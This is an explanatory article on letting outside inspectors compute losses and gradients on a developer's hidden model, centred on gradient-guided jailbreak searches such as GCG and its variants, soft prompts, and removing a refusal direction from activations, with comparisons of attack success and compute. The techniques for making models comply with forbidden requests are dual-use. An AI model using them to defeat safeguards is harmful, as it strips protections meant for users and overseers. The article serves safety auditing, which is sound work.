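# Testing a model through its gradients and losses while its weights stay hidden and unchanged

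## What is gradient access without the weights?

Gradient access is an arrangement in which the developer of an AI model uses it to compute numbers called losses and gradients for an outside party, but keeps the model itself. This is useful when an inspector wants to know what a language model can do and the developer will not hand over its weights. The inspector might work for a foreign government that is checking a rival's model under an agreement to limit dangerous AI. The weights are the learned numbers that define the model, and the developer withholds them because anyone who copies them can run the model. But the developer may be willing to run calculations on its own machines and send back the results.

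Most testing today consists of asking a model questions and reading its answers. Losses and gradients come from the calculation that produces those answers, so we need to describe that calculation first.

### Loss and gradients in a model with two weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers (several thousand in a large model). The model's layers combine the embeddings with the weights through arithmetic and produce one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The computation from input to probabilities is called the forward pass. Software writes an answer by sampling, which means drawing a token according to the probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating the process.

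The forward pass can also score a text that somebody else wrote. At each position the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $t_1$ to $t_n$ are the tokens of the text, which the inspector supplies. The model does not generate any text. Its loss would be 0 if it gave every correct token a probability of 1, and 0.69 if it gave each one a probability of one half.

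For example, a toy model might have two weights and a vocabulary of two tokens, *tea* and *coffee*. The prompt is the single word *hot*, whose embedding is one number, $x = 2$. The model multiplies $x$ by the first weight, $w_{tea} = 0.6$, to get a logit of 1.2 for *tea*, and by the second, $w_{coffee} = 0.1$, to get a logit of 0.2 for *coffee*. Softmax converts these logits to probabilities of 0.73 for *tea* and 0.27 for *coffee*. If the inspector asks how well the model predicts *coffee* after *hot*, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31.

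The backward pass starts from that loss and works back through the same arithmetic, using the chain rule of calculus, to find how fast the loss would change with each number that went into it. With softmax the first step is simple. The slope of the loss with respect to a logit is the probability of that token, less one if the token is the target. That makes 0.73 for *tea* and −0.73 for *coffee*. Two kinds of gradient follow from these slopes:

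- The input gradient is the slope with respect to the embedding: $0.73 \times 0.6 - 0.73 \times 0.1 = 0.37$. Lowering $x$ a little should therefore make *coffee* more likely. It does: at $x = 1.9$ the loss is 1.28.
- The parameter gradient is the slope with respect to the weights: $0.73 \times 2 = 1.46$ for $w_{tea}$ and −1.46 for $w_{coffee}$.

(In a real model the embeddings are learned too, and count among the weights. The toy keeps them apart so that the two gradients are easier to tell from each other.)

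In a large model, both gradients are long lists of numbers. For a prompt of 20 tokens, with embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, the input gradient has 81,920 numbers. The parameter gradient has one number for every weight, and there can be a trillion weights. A single backward pass computes all the numbers in either gradient. Someone who could see only losses would have to change the embedding values or weights slightly, one at a time, and measure the loss after each change.

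In training, an optimiser would next subtract a small multiple of the parameter gradient from the weights. With a multiple of 0.1, the toy's weights become 0.45 and 0.25, and the loss on *coffee* falls from 1.31 to 0.92. With gradient access as defined here, the inspector gets the loss and the slopes, but the weights do not change. The inspector therefore cannot use fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, to find abilities that the model does not normally show.

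### Where gradient access sits among the levels of access

People who write about AI audits classify access by how much of the model's calculation an outside auditor can see. The usual terms come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines them for AI. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model samples from. White-box access covers everything, including weights, gradients and the ability to fine-tune.

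They also added "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any process on the model indirectly but not copy its weights. They class it as grey-box access that is very close to white-box. In practice, it permits every white-box technique they list except copying the weights.

| Operation | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers | yes | yes | yes | yes |
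| Read log-probabilities | no | often | yes | yes |
| Compute the loss on a chosen text | no | sometimes | yes | yes |
| Compute gradients | no | no | yes | yes |
| Fine-tune | no | schemes differ | yes | yes |
| Copy the weights | no | no | no | yes |

The row for loss says "sometimes" because the answer depends on which log-probabilities the interface gives. Loss is an average of log-probabilities, so an interface that gives them for any text the inspector sends also gives the loss. But many interfaces could be called "grey-box" while giving log-probabilities only for tokens the model has just written, and the inspector can't use those to score somebody else's document.

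Gradient access as described here is narrower than de facto white-box access. It covers the first four rows of the table but not fine-tuning or arbitrary processes.

A newer scheme draws the lines elsewhere. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, were responding to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. They propose three access levels, each of which combines access to the model with information about it:

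- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, and might suit a minor update to an existing model.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a release with a significant jump in capability.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step-change, or for cases where a deployment decision hangs on the result.

Charnock and colleagues place log-probabilities, logits and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data at the grey-box level (AL2), and full access to gradients at the white-box level. Casper and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from grey-box access. Under the first scheme, an evaluator with AL2 access might be able to change a model's weights without ever seeing a gradient. An inspector negotiating access would therefore do better to list the operations they need than to ask for "grey-box" or "white-box" access.

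AL3 also carries the greatest security risk, because gradients and activations (the intermediate numbers inside the network) make it easier to reverse-engineer a model. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce that risk by keeping the parameters on their own servers and providing access through an interface.

### Two interfaces that compute on hosted weights

Such interfaces exist, but the best-known ones serve models whose weights are already public. One is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service funded by the US National Science Foundation. Researchers use it through software called NNsight. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two work. A researcher writes ordinary code in PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks, to specify where to read or change the model's internal values. NNsight first records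 the steps as a graph, then sends the graph to the server, which inserts it into the model's own computation.

The server returns only the values that the researcher marks with `.save()`, which can be outputs, activations or gradients. It blocks direct access to the parameters and accepts only operations on an approved list, mainly so that many users can share one copy of a model without interfering with one another.

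The code for a gradient is short. In an example from NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices*, the user names the output of one layer, adds up the logits, runs a backward pass from the sum and saves the gradient at the named layer. If the user replaces the sum with the loss on a chosen text, and the layer with the embeddings, the saved value is the input gradient from the toy example, computed on a full-scale model. Running the code remotely is also practical. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed a common kind of intervention on models of up to 66 billion parameters and found that remote execution added a roughly constant delay whatever the model's size. From about 3 billion parameters upwards, the remote service was faster than the researchers' own computing node.

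NDIF gives no access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, but its designers argue that companies could adopt the same approach. A partial precedent is Garçon, an internal system Anthropic built so its own staff could inspect large models on a remote cluster. However, Garçon runs any code the user writes, which is reasonable for colleagues but not for a rival's inspector. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024), a memo by a member of the NDIF team, describes safety audits as a future use, with limits on outgoing data to protect closed weights.

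The other interface is Tinker, a commercial service from Thinking Machines that lets customers fine-tune models on the company's hardware. According to its *TrainingClient* reference page, a customer can call `forward` to compute a loss without gradients, `forward_backward` to run a forward and a backward pass, and `optim_step` to update the weights. A customer who never calls `optim_step` can test the model without changing it.

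According to the field list in Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.ForwardBackwardOutput*, `forward_backward` returns the type of the output records, a set of output values for each example, and summary metrics. It does not return gradients, although the reference page lists outputs, loss "and gradients". For the standard loss, the output values are the log-probabilities of the target tokens, as Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* explains, and the metrics include the loss, summed over tokens, not averaged. The customer can give prompt tokens a weight of zero so that only the answer counts toward the loss. The gradients accumulate on the server until `optim_step` applies them.

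Tinker even lets customers use a loss formula of their own without sending it to the server. An older edition of Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* sets out the method:

1. The server runs a forward pass and returns the log-probabilities.
2. The customer's computer works out the custom loss and its slope with respect to each log-probability.
3. It sends those slopes back as weights on an ordinary loss, and the server's backward pass then produces exactly the gradient that the custom formula would have given.

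The extra forward pass increases computation by half. The method appeals to an inspector because it keeps the scoring rule private, though not the texts.

Tinker is an imperfect template for inspections for two reasons. First, it uses low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so its parameter gradients are for the added weights. Second, its weights are not secret. Thinking Machines' overview page, *Tinker*, describes a service for open-weight models whose customers can download the weights they have trained. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company's own first model, Inkling, is also free to download. An inspector could measure losses through an interface like Tinker's but would need one like NNsight's to see an input gradient, and neither has yet been used to protect a model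 whose owner wanted to keep it secret.

### How much access evaluators get, and whether they need more

Outside evaluators rarely see any of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed third-party assessment as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only black-box access. A small but growing number of projects with government institutes had gone deeper, for example by reading a model's written reasoning or internal documents, but grey-box and white-box access remained "highly limited". Time is also short. The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. That leaves little time to build tests around gradients, even where a developer would allow them.

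*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) makes a good case that every audit needs at least black-box access. Querying a model gives direct evidence about that model, whereas evidence about its training data or training procedure settles little, because the same data or procedure can produce many models that behave differently. Black-box tests also work across architectures, cost less, and expose no trade secrets. Cen and Alur compare them to crash-testing a car, and say that an auditor with the weights could also inspect every component. They add that results from black-box tests are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice.

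Much of this argument does not apply to gradient access. Cen and Alur's point about attribution concerns training data, training procedures and untrained designs, whereas a gradient comes from the trained model, as an answer does. They also accept that black-box access is not always sufficient and that auditors may need log-probabilities too. The guarantee about behaviour looks too strong. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors can also try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

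Their argument does count against treating a gradient as a finding in its own right. A gradient of 0.37 shows nothing about harm until someone connects it to something the model does, or could do, for a user, whereas a crash test directly shows what happens to the car.

The difficulty of making that connection depends on what the inspector wants to know. The input gradient helps in testing whether someone can overcome the model's safeguards, because it indicates which changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely. To test whether the model holds dangerous knowledge, whether or not it will share it, the inspector can measure the loss on texts that contain that knowledge. The inspector can also use the input gradient to study what drives a particular answer, since it measures how strongly each token affects the output.

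## How does a gradient guide the search for an adversarial input?

An inspector can test a model's safeguards by searching for an adversarial suffix, a short run of tokens that makes the model comply when added to a forbidden request. The input gradient gives the effect of slightly changing the numbers in a token's embedding. But a user can only replace one token with another, which changes all the numbers in that token's embedding at once, often by a lot. The standard search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), therefore uses the gradient to guess which replacements are worth trying, and then tries them. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method.

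### The search problem

The inspector fixes a request and the reply they want to see, and leaves some suffix tokens free, usually 20. They then look for the suffix $s$ that minimises the loss on the target reply:

$$L(s) = -\log p(\text{target reply} \mid \text{request}, s)$$

This is the loss from the previous section, except that it sums over the tokens of the reply instead of averaging over them. For a fixed reply, the best suffix is the same either way.

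The search works the same way whether the target is a harmless sentence or the start of a dangerous answer. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, ran GCG on ordinary English requests to make small models begin their replies with "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:").

To test refusals, Zou and colleagues target only the opening of a compliant reply, an affirmative phrase that repeats the request. Many full answers would count as compliance, and the model may assign some of them a much higher probability than the one the inspector wrote down. A model that has begun to comply also tends to continue complying. But the opening can't be too short, because if the target were just "Sure", the search might find a suffix that instructs the model to ignore the request and tell a joke.

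There are too many possible suffixes to try them all. Llama 2, an open model that many of these studies use, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are $32{,}000^{20}$ suffixes of 20 tokens, or about $10^{90}$. Even finding the best single replacement in an existing suffix would take 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 forward passes, while GCG uses only 512 to choose a replacement.

### From a slope to a ranking of tokens

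Let $e$ be the embedding of the current token at some position in the suffix, and $g$ the input gradient there. For a very small move away from $e$, the change in the loss is the move multiplied by the slope, added up over all the numbers in the embedding. GCG applies the same formula to the whole jump from the current token to a candidate token $v$ with embedding $e_v$:

$$L(e_v) - L(e) \approx (e_v - e)\cdot g$$

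A more negative result indicates a more promising swap. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out this derivation and notes that $e \cdot g$ is the same for every candidate at a given position, so the ranking depends only on $e_v \cdot g$. One backward pass gives $g$ at all 20 positions, and multiplying it by the model's table of embeddings gives a score for each of the 640,000 possible swaps.

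In practice, software gets the scores directly by writing each token as a "one-hot" vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. Normally a model looks up a token's embedding in a table, and a lookup has no gradient. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains that multiplying the one-hot vector by the table gives the same embedding through an operation that does have a gradient. The gradient with respect to the one-hot vector has one number, $e_v \cdot g$, for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. Two earlier methods, HotFlip and AutoPrompt, also used this trick.

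The embedding table is part of the weights, so it is hidden from the inspector. If the developer returns only the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the inspector cannot work out which tokens score best. The developer's machine has to multiply the gradient by the embedding table and send back either the scores or a list of the best tokens.

### One step of GCG

With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, a step goes as follows:

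1. A backward pass produces a score for every possible swap at every position in the suffix.
2. For each position, the program shortlists the 256 tokens with the most negative scores.
3. It draws 512 swaps at random. For each one, it picks a position and then a token from that position's shortlist, which gives a new suffix that differs from the current one in a single token.
4. It runs a forward pass on each of the 512 suffixes and measures the true loss.
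5. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and starts again from there.

The method is called "greedy" because it always takes the best candidate, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time. The current suffix is not among the candidates, so the loss can go up if all 512 are worse.

Step 3 is the main difference from AutoPrompt, which picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. With the same number of forward passes, GCG made Llama 2 produce an exact target string in 57% of cases, compared with 3% for AutoPrompt, although the change seemed minor to Zou and colleagues.

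To see why step 4 is necessary, take a toy model whose embeddings have only two numbers. The request is a question about breakfast, and the target is Akar's German sentence. At one position in the suffix the current token has the embedding (0, 0), the gradient there is (−0.5, −0.3), and the loss is 2.0. There are three candidates:

| Candidate | Embedding | Predicted change | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
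|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Berlin* | (1, 1) | −0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| *Brot* | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| *bitte* | (0, 1) | −0.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The predicted change for *Berlin* is 1 × (−0.5) + 1 × (−0.3) = −0.8, the best of the three. But when the loss is measured with a forward pass, *Berlin* makes the German reply less likely than before. The token with the weakest prediction, *bitte*, has the lowest measured loss, so GCG keeps it. The prediction is wrong because it uses the slope at (0, 0) for the whole distance to the new token, while the slope of a real model's loss changes along the way. A shortlist of two would have dropped *bitte* before anyone measured its loss, which is a good reason to keep the shortlist long and sample from it evenly.

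The gradient's ranking of tokens may be no more reliable on real models. Cardoso and colleagues used gradient-guided swaps to find texts that strongly activate chosen internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The tokens that improved the loss were spread almost evenly across the ranking. In about half its rounds of swaps, their own method uses no gradient and instead draws tokens to which the model gives a high probability at that point in the text. The gradient may do better against refusals, since activating a feature is a different goal from obtaining a target reply. Still, the result is a reason to treat the gradient's scores only as suggestions.

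### What a search costs

For each 20-token suffix, Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps and tested 512 candidates at each step, which required 256,000 forward passes and 500 gradient calculations. Each gradient needs a forward pass and a backward pass, and a backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. The 500 gradients therefore take about as much computation as 1,500 forward passes, less than 1% of the total. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, say the search takes tens of minutes for a single prompt.

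Only one request in each step of GCG needs a gradient. An interface that returned only the loss on any reply the inspector chose could handle all the others. Gradient access allows a better choice of which 512 swaps to measure.

Each step takes more computation when the inspector wants one suffix that works on many requests. Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix over 25 requests by scaling the gradients so that no request dominated, then summing the gradients and the losses across requests. They added a new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. Once all 25 were included, each step took 12,800 forward passes. The gradients and losses can also be summed across several models, as long as the models divide text into the same tokens, because their scores then refer to the same list of candidates. An inspector could therefore combine scores from the hidden model with scores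 from a model of their own.

### What later methods changed

Ranking by $(e_v - e)\cdot g$ favors distant tokens, because the size of the product grows with the length of the jump as well as its alignment with the downhill direction. If the toy example had a fourth candidate at (3, −1), its predicted change would be −1.2, better than *Berlin*'s −0.8, even though it moves the second number the wrong way. Xu and colleagues first rank tokens by the cosine of the angle between each jump and the downhill direction, which is 1 for perfect alignment, and shortlist those with the highest values. *Berlin* scores 0.97 and the fourth candidate 0.65. They then draw tokens from the shortlist for testing, with a higher probability for tokens with larger predicted drops.

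The new ranking would not have fixed the toy search, since *Berlin* still comes first and *bitte* last among the original three. In tests of Xu and colleagues' method, TAO-Attack, the ranking reduced the average number of steps from 702 to 620. Changing the loss reduced it much further. With GCG's loss, a model can produce the target opening and then refuse, so Xu and colleagues added a penalty for refusals that follow the opening. They also dropped a target template borrowed from earlier work. Together, these changes lowered the average to 261 steps. A further penalty, applied once the opening appears, discourages the model's current harmless continuation and lowered the average to 243. An inspector may gain more from choosing the target well than from improving the search.

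GCG also forgets each gradient as soon as it has used it. Zhang and Wei keep a running average instead, a standard device in training called momentum:

$$\bar g \leftarrow \mu\,\bar g + (1-\mu)\,g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient at the current step, and $\mu$ sets how slowly old gradients fade. The method, known as MAC, is identical to GCG at $\mu = 0$ and otherwise changes only the gradient used in each step. The best results came at $\mu = 0.6$, where the newest gradient makes up 40% of the average. Momentum made almost no difference to suffixes for single requests. It helped more with suffixes shared among 20 requests, where gradients vary from one request to the next, though results varied widely between runs.

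GCG is also wasteful because it measures 512 swaps and keeps only one, even if several lowered the loss. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduces I-GCG, which combines the best few single-token swaps into suffixes with several changes at once. I-GCG has to measure these combinations too, since swaps that help separately may not help together. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that avoids those extra measurements. The method uses the gradient to select promising positions and changes a random group of them in each candidate. The group size is the square root of the number of positions selected, so 16 promising positions would mean 4 swaps.

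All these methods repeatedly change a single suffix to lower its loss, and they can get stuck when no available swap lowers it further, even though much better suffixes exist. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds randomness to escape. Its version sometimes accepts a candidate other than the best, with a probability that falls exponentially as the candidate's loss rises above the lowest. At a "temperature" of 0.1, the toy search would accept *bitte* about 95% of the time and *Brot* about 5%. The benefit is unproven, because when GPT-4o judged the replies, the success rate matched plain GCG's to within the margin of error.

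Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) had more success with several searches, in *Breadth Beats Depth*. Their procedure, BOSS, spends the usual 500 steps differently:

- It starts with 10 separate runs of 30 steps each.
- It picks the 4 most promising suffixes and continues each for another 50 steps.
- It chooses the final suffix from all 14 results.

BOSS selects promising suffixes using the number of requests with a low loss, the average loss, and the average loss over the hardest requests. The overall average alone can mislead because a request can still have a loss well above zero after the suffix succeeds on it, and the search may keep reducing that loss without making progress on the harder requests. On Llama 2, BOSS raised plain GCG's success rate from 44% to 79% with about the same number of steps. Since BOSS only determines which searches to continue, it can run on top of GCG or I-GCG.

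The free tokens can also come before the request instead of after it. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG this way on five open models in *Beyond Suffixes*. Neither position was better across all five, so an inspector who tests only suffixes could miss a weakness.

### Searching between tokens

*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) describes Soft-GCG, which avoids the jumps between tokens for most of the search. Each position in the suffix holds a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, and the model receives the weighted average of their embeddings. For example, a half-and-half mixture of *Brot* and *bitte* has the embedding (0.5, 0.5), which belongs to no token. The mixture weights can change smoothly, so the search can follow the gradient in small steps, as training does.

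The mixture weights come from a softmax with random noise and a temperature. At a high temperature the mixture is broad. As the temperature falls, typically from 2.0 to 0.1, one token comes to dominate at each position, and at the end the program keeps the token with the highest score. The gradual cooling matters because of what Cakar and colleagues call the "projection gap", where a mixture that works well can stop working when real tokens replace it. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass instead of hundreds of forward passes, and the whole search ran 33 times faster than GCG. The result can also be used as a starting point for an ordinary GCG search.

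A soft prompt does not have to consist of real tokens. The inspector treats the suffix as 20 lists of numbers and adjusts them by gradient descent to lower the loss, while the weights stay fixed. The result can't be typed into a chat window, but it is usually easier to find than a suffix of real tokens. The backward pass takes up much of the computation in this search. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni et al., 2026) replaces it with a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's activations partway through the forward pass. For attacks that take a single step in embedding space, this increased the number of successful attacks per second by 532%, although a smaller share of attempts succeeded. The formula has to be fitted to true gradients again for each use. GCG would gain little from it, because GCG would still have to measure the loss of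 each candidate.

An inspector can also change a model's activations while it runs. One common method is to add a steering vector. To make one for German, Akar ran a model on matching German and English texts, recorded the activations at chosen layers, and took the average difference $v$. Adding a multiple of it, $\alpha v$, to the activations during a later run pushes the model towards German. This method needs forward passes but no gradients, though an inspector could also use gradients to optimise the added vector.

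The opposite operation removes a direction. If $\hat r$ is a vector of length 1 that points along some feature, then

$$x' = x - (x\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

leaves the activation $x$ with no component along it. With $x = (3, 4)$ and $\hat r = (0, 1)$, for example, the result is (3, 0). Cakar and colleagues build on earlier work by Arditi and others, who found a direction of this kind for refusal in open chat models. Removing it at every layer largely stopped the models from refusing.

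Akar's experiments compare these interventions with real tokens. Besides the plain GCG search, Akar ran one for suffixes that reproduce the activations a steering vector would cause. On 30 requests to Gemma 2 2B, adding the German vector directly at $\alpha = 2$ produced German replies 90% of the time. Imitating the vector with a suffix of real tokens produced them 87% of the time, and imitating it with a soft prompt 93%. With the weaker vector at $\alpha = 1$, the gap was much wider, at 97% for soft prompts and 53% for real tokens. On another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, the stronger vector led to many empty replies, and soft prompts did worse than real tokens. When Akar replaced each soft token with the nearest real one, none of the replies were in German. An inspector who finds a soft prompt that overcomes a refusal therefore can't simply convert it into something a user could type.

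These methods also require access that an inspection agreement may not cover. For a soft prompt, the interface must accept embeddings in place of tokens. To change activations, the inspector needs permission to write into the model's computation as well as receive losses and gradients. The weights stay unchanged, but removing a direction from the activations at every layer has the same effect as a certain edit to the weights. A developer who agreed to inspection on condition that nobody modified the model might reasonably object, so the agreement should say whether it allows changes to activations.

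### What crosses to the inspector at each step

How much data leaves the developer's machine depends on where the search program runs. The table covers the case where it runs on the inspector's computer and the developer's machine only answers requests. The figures are for one request, with a 20-token suffix, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers.

| Method | Inspector sends | Developer's machine returns |
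|---|---|---|
| GCG | 512 candidate suffixes | 640,000 swap scores, or shortlists with 5,120 tokens in all; then 512 losses |
| TAO-Attack | 256 candidate suffixes | Shortlists ranked by direction, with predicted drops; 256 losses; the model's current reply |
| MAC | Same as GCG | All 640,000 scores, so that the inspector can average them; then the losses |
| I-GCG | GCG's candidates, then the combined ones | Same as GCG, plus a loss for each combination |
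| BOSS | Same as the method it runs | Same as that method, plus separate losses for each request at the end of a run |
| Soft-GCG | 640,000 token weights | 640,000 gradient numbers |
| Soft prompt | 81,920 embedding values | 81,920 gradient numbers |
| Changed activations | 4,096 numbers for each layer changed | Average activations while building the vector; after that, only replies |

The developer's machine has to do TAO-Attack's ranking, because the cosine depends on the distance between two embeddings, which the inspector cannot calculate from the swap scores. MAC can also work with shortlists if the developer's machine keeps the running average.

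Over 500 steps, a GCG search that exports every score sends out 320 million numbers, while one that exports shortlists sends about 2.6 million token labels and no gradient values. If the developer runs the inspector's whole program, it needs to send out only the finished suffix and its loss, whichever method the inspector chooses. The inspector then has to trust that the developer ran the program as written. The developer has a strong reason to prefer this arrangement because each swap score is a product of the gradient and the embedding table, and so reveals some information about the weights.

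## How much more does gradient search find than querying alone?

Gradient access could improve a test of a model's safeguards in three ways. It could reveal failures that an inspector would miss by querying alone, or reveal the same failures with less computation. And if a gradient search finds no failures, the inspector could have better grounds for believing that the safeguards hold. Most studies report only an attack success rate, so we have to work out which of these gains each study tests.

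The answer also depends on what "querying" includes. Some attacks need only the text of the model's replies, while others also need log-probabilities. An inspector who can use log-probabilities to measure losses already has most of what GCG needs.

### Failures that queries miss

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences. Some of these were meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email. They used four kinds of attack:

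- Gradient attacks search for prompts in the same general way as GCG.
- In reinforcement learning, a second language model proposes prompts, receives a score for each, and is trained on the scores.
- In the search attack, a language model suggests changes to the most successful prompts so far.
- For human attacks, they held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the papers that introduced those defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks had no tight limit on computation, so the results show which failures exist but not how much computation it takes to find them.

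For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Their main results include a gradient attack against only one defence, RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. Both figures are so close to 100% that the comparison can't show whether either attack finds failures the other misses.

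Nasr and colleagues nevertheless call gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and recommend attacks that work directly on text. They note that small changes in wording can change a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways, which makes the gradient a poor guide. Simple gradient methods break defended image classifiers far more reliably than people can, but people are still better at breaking language models. On a subset of the tests, the contest participants together broke every defence, while the search attack succeeded 69% of the time. Their view of gradients is mostly expert judgement, since they made only one direct comparison.

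On many models, few failures are left for gradients to find. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 attacks that need only the model's replies, allowing up to 100 calls to the target model per request. The best attack, which uses a second model to rewrite the request, succeeded on 98.7% of HarmBench requests on average across five models, so gradient search could add at most 1.3 percentage points. Gradient search has more room to help on models that withstand query-only attacks.

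Gradient search seems to have revealed something new in one case. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested the small open model Qwen3-4B with and without additional safety training. The training lowered the success rate from 98% to 75% for an attack that used a second model to rewrite requests, and from 86% to 83% for one that used fixed templates. But the success rate of GCG, a gradient search, rose from 36% to 67%. An inspector who could only read replies would have concluded that the training made the model safer. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which consisted of attacks in ordinary language, whereas GCG's suffixes are usually strings that no person would write. Both text attacks still succeeded more often than GCG on the retrained model, so GCG revealed a different weakness rather than a higher overall risk. A search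 that used only the loss might also have found this weakness.

### The cost of finding the same failures

Ehghaghi and colleagues also measured how much computation each attack needed, in TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations). Their totals include computation by the target model, any attacker model, and the model that judged the replies. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. "Attacker model" refers to PAIR, a method in which a second model rewrites the request after seeing the target's last reply. "Templates" are eight ready-made ways of disguising a request, such as presenting it as role-play.

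| Attack | Access needed | TFLOPs to succeed on half the requests | Success after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradients and losses | 400 | 73% |
| Attacker model | Replies | 39 | 97% |
| Templates | Replies | 23 | 94% |

GCG ran for only ten steps, with 128 candidates at each, so it evaluated 1,280 suffixes per request, compared with 256,000 in a standard search. The 73% is therefore weak evidence of what GCG would find in a full run.

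The compute figure is more informative because a longer run would not change it. One of these GCG steps takes roughly 200 TFLOPs on a model of this size, by the formula Ehghaghi and colleagues used. GCG therefore succeeded on half the requests after an average of about two steps. Most of those requests needed hardly any searching, and GCG used a lot of compute because it measured more than a hundred suffixes before producing each reply. Between the versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights, the compute needed rose 20-fold for GCG and less than threefold for templates. If that trend continues, gradient search will be a poor way to find easy failures in the largest models.

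However, the ranking of GCG and attacker models depends on the setup. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, ran GCG and PAIR on ten open models with a system prompt that asked for safe behaviour. GCG succeeded 28% of the time on average and PAIR 13%, the reverse of the order in the table. They used HarmBench's settings for GCG instead of a ten-step limit, and a different attacker model for PAIR.

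Both did far worse than PRS, a random search guided by log-probabilities, which succeeded 89% of the time. This shows that an inspector can do very well without gradients. But PRS places its suffix inside a long handwritten template, while GCG adds its suffix to the bare request, so the result does not show that random swaps are better than gradient-guided ones.

The choice of unit matters too. He and colleagues argue against using computation as the only measure, partly because outsiders can't calculate it for a closed model. They count calls to the target instead, and find that the ranking of attacks depends on how many calls are allowed. With 5 calls per request to Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which explores a branching set of rewritten prompts, beat Best-of-N, which makes repeated random changes to the request, by 60.5% to 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N won by 96% to 91.5%. An inspector with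 a few days on a developer's machines should find out whether calls, computation or time will run out first, because GCG is a bad choice if calls are the limit.

None of these comparisons isolates the gradient's effect, because the attacks differ in many other ways. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) ran the best test of that effect in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*. Their method, RAILS, draws swaps at random where GCG uses the gradient, and then keeps the candidate with the lowest loss, as GCG does. They compared a basic version of RAILS with GCG on Llama 2 7B, using 20-token suffixes and about 250,000 evaluations for each. Random swaps succeeded on 42% (±4 points) of requests and GCG on 45% (±5 points), so the gradient made no measurable difference in this test.

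A suffix with a low loss can still lead to a refusal, so the full version of RAILS keeps every suffix it has measured and tries a selection of them, half chosen for low loss and half taken from different stages of the search. It also uses a stricter loss and makes several attempts per request. It succeeded 80% of the time, a large improvement that came mostly from the selection, which GCG could also use.

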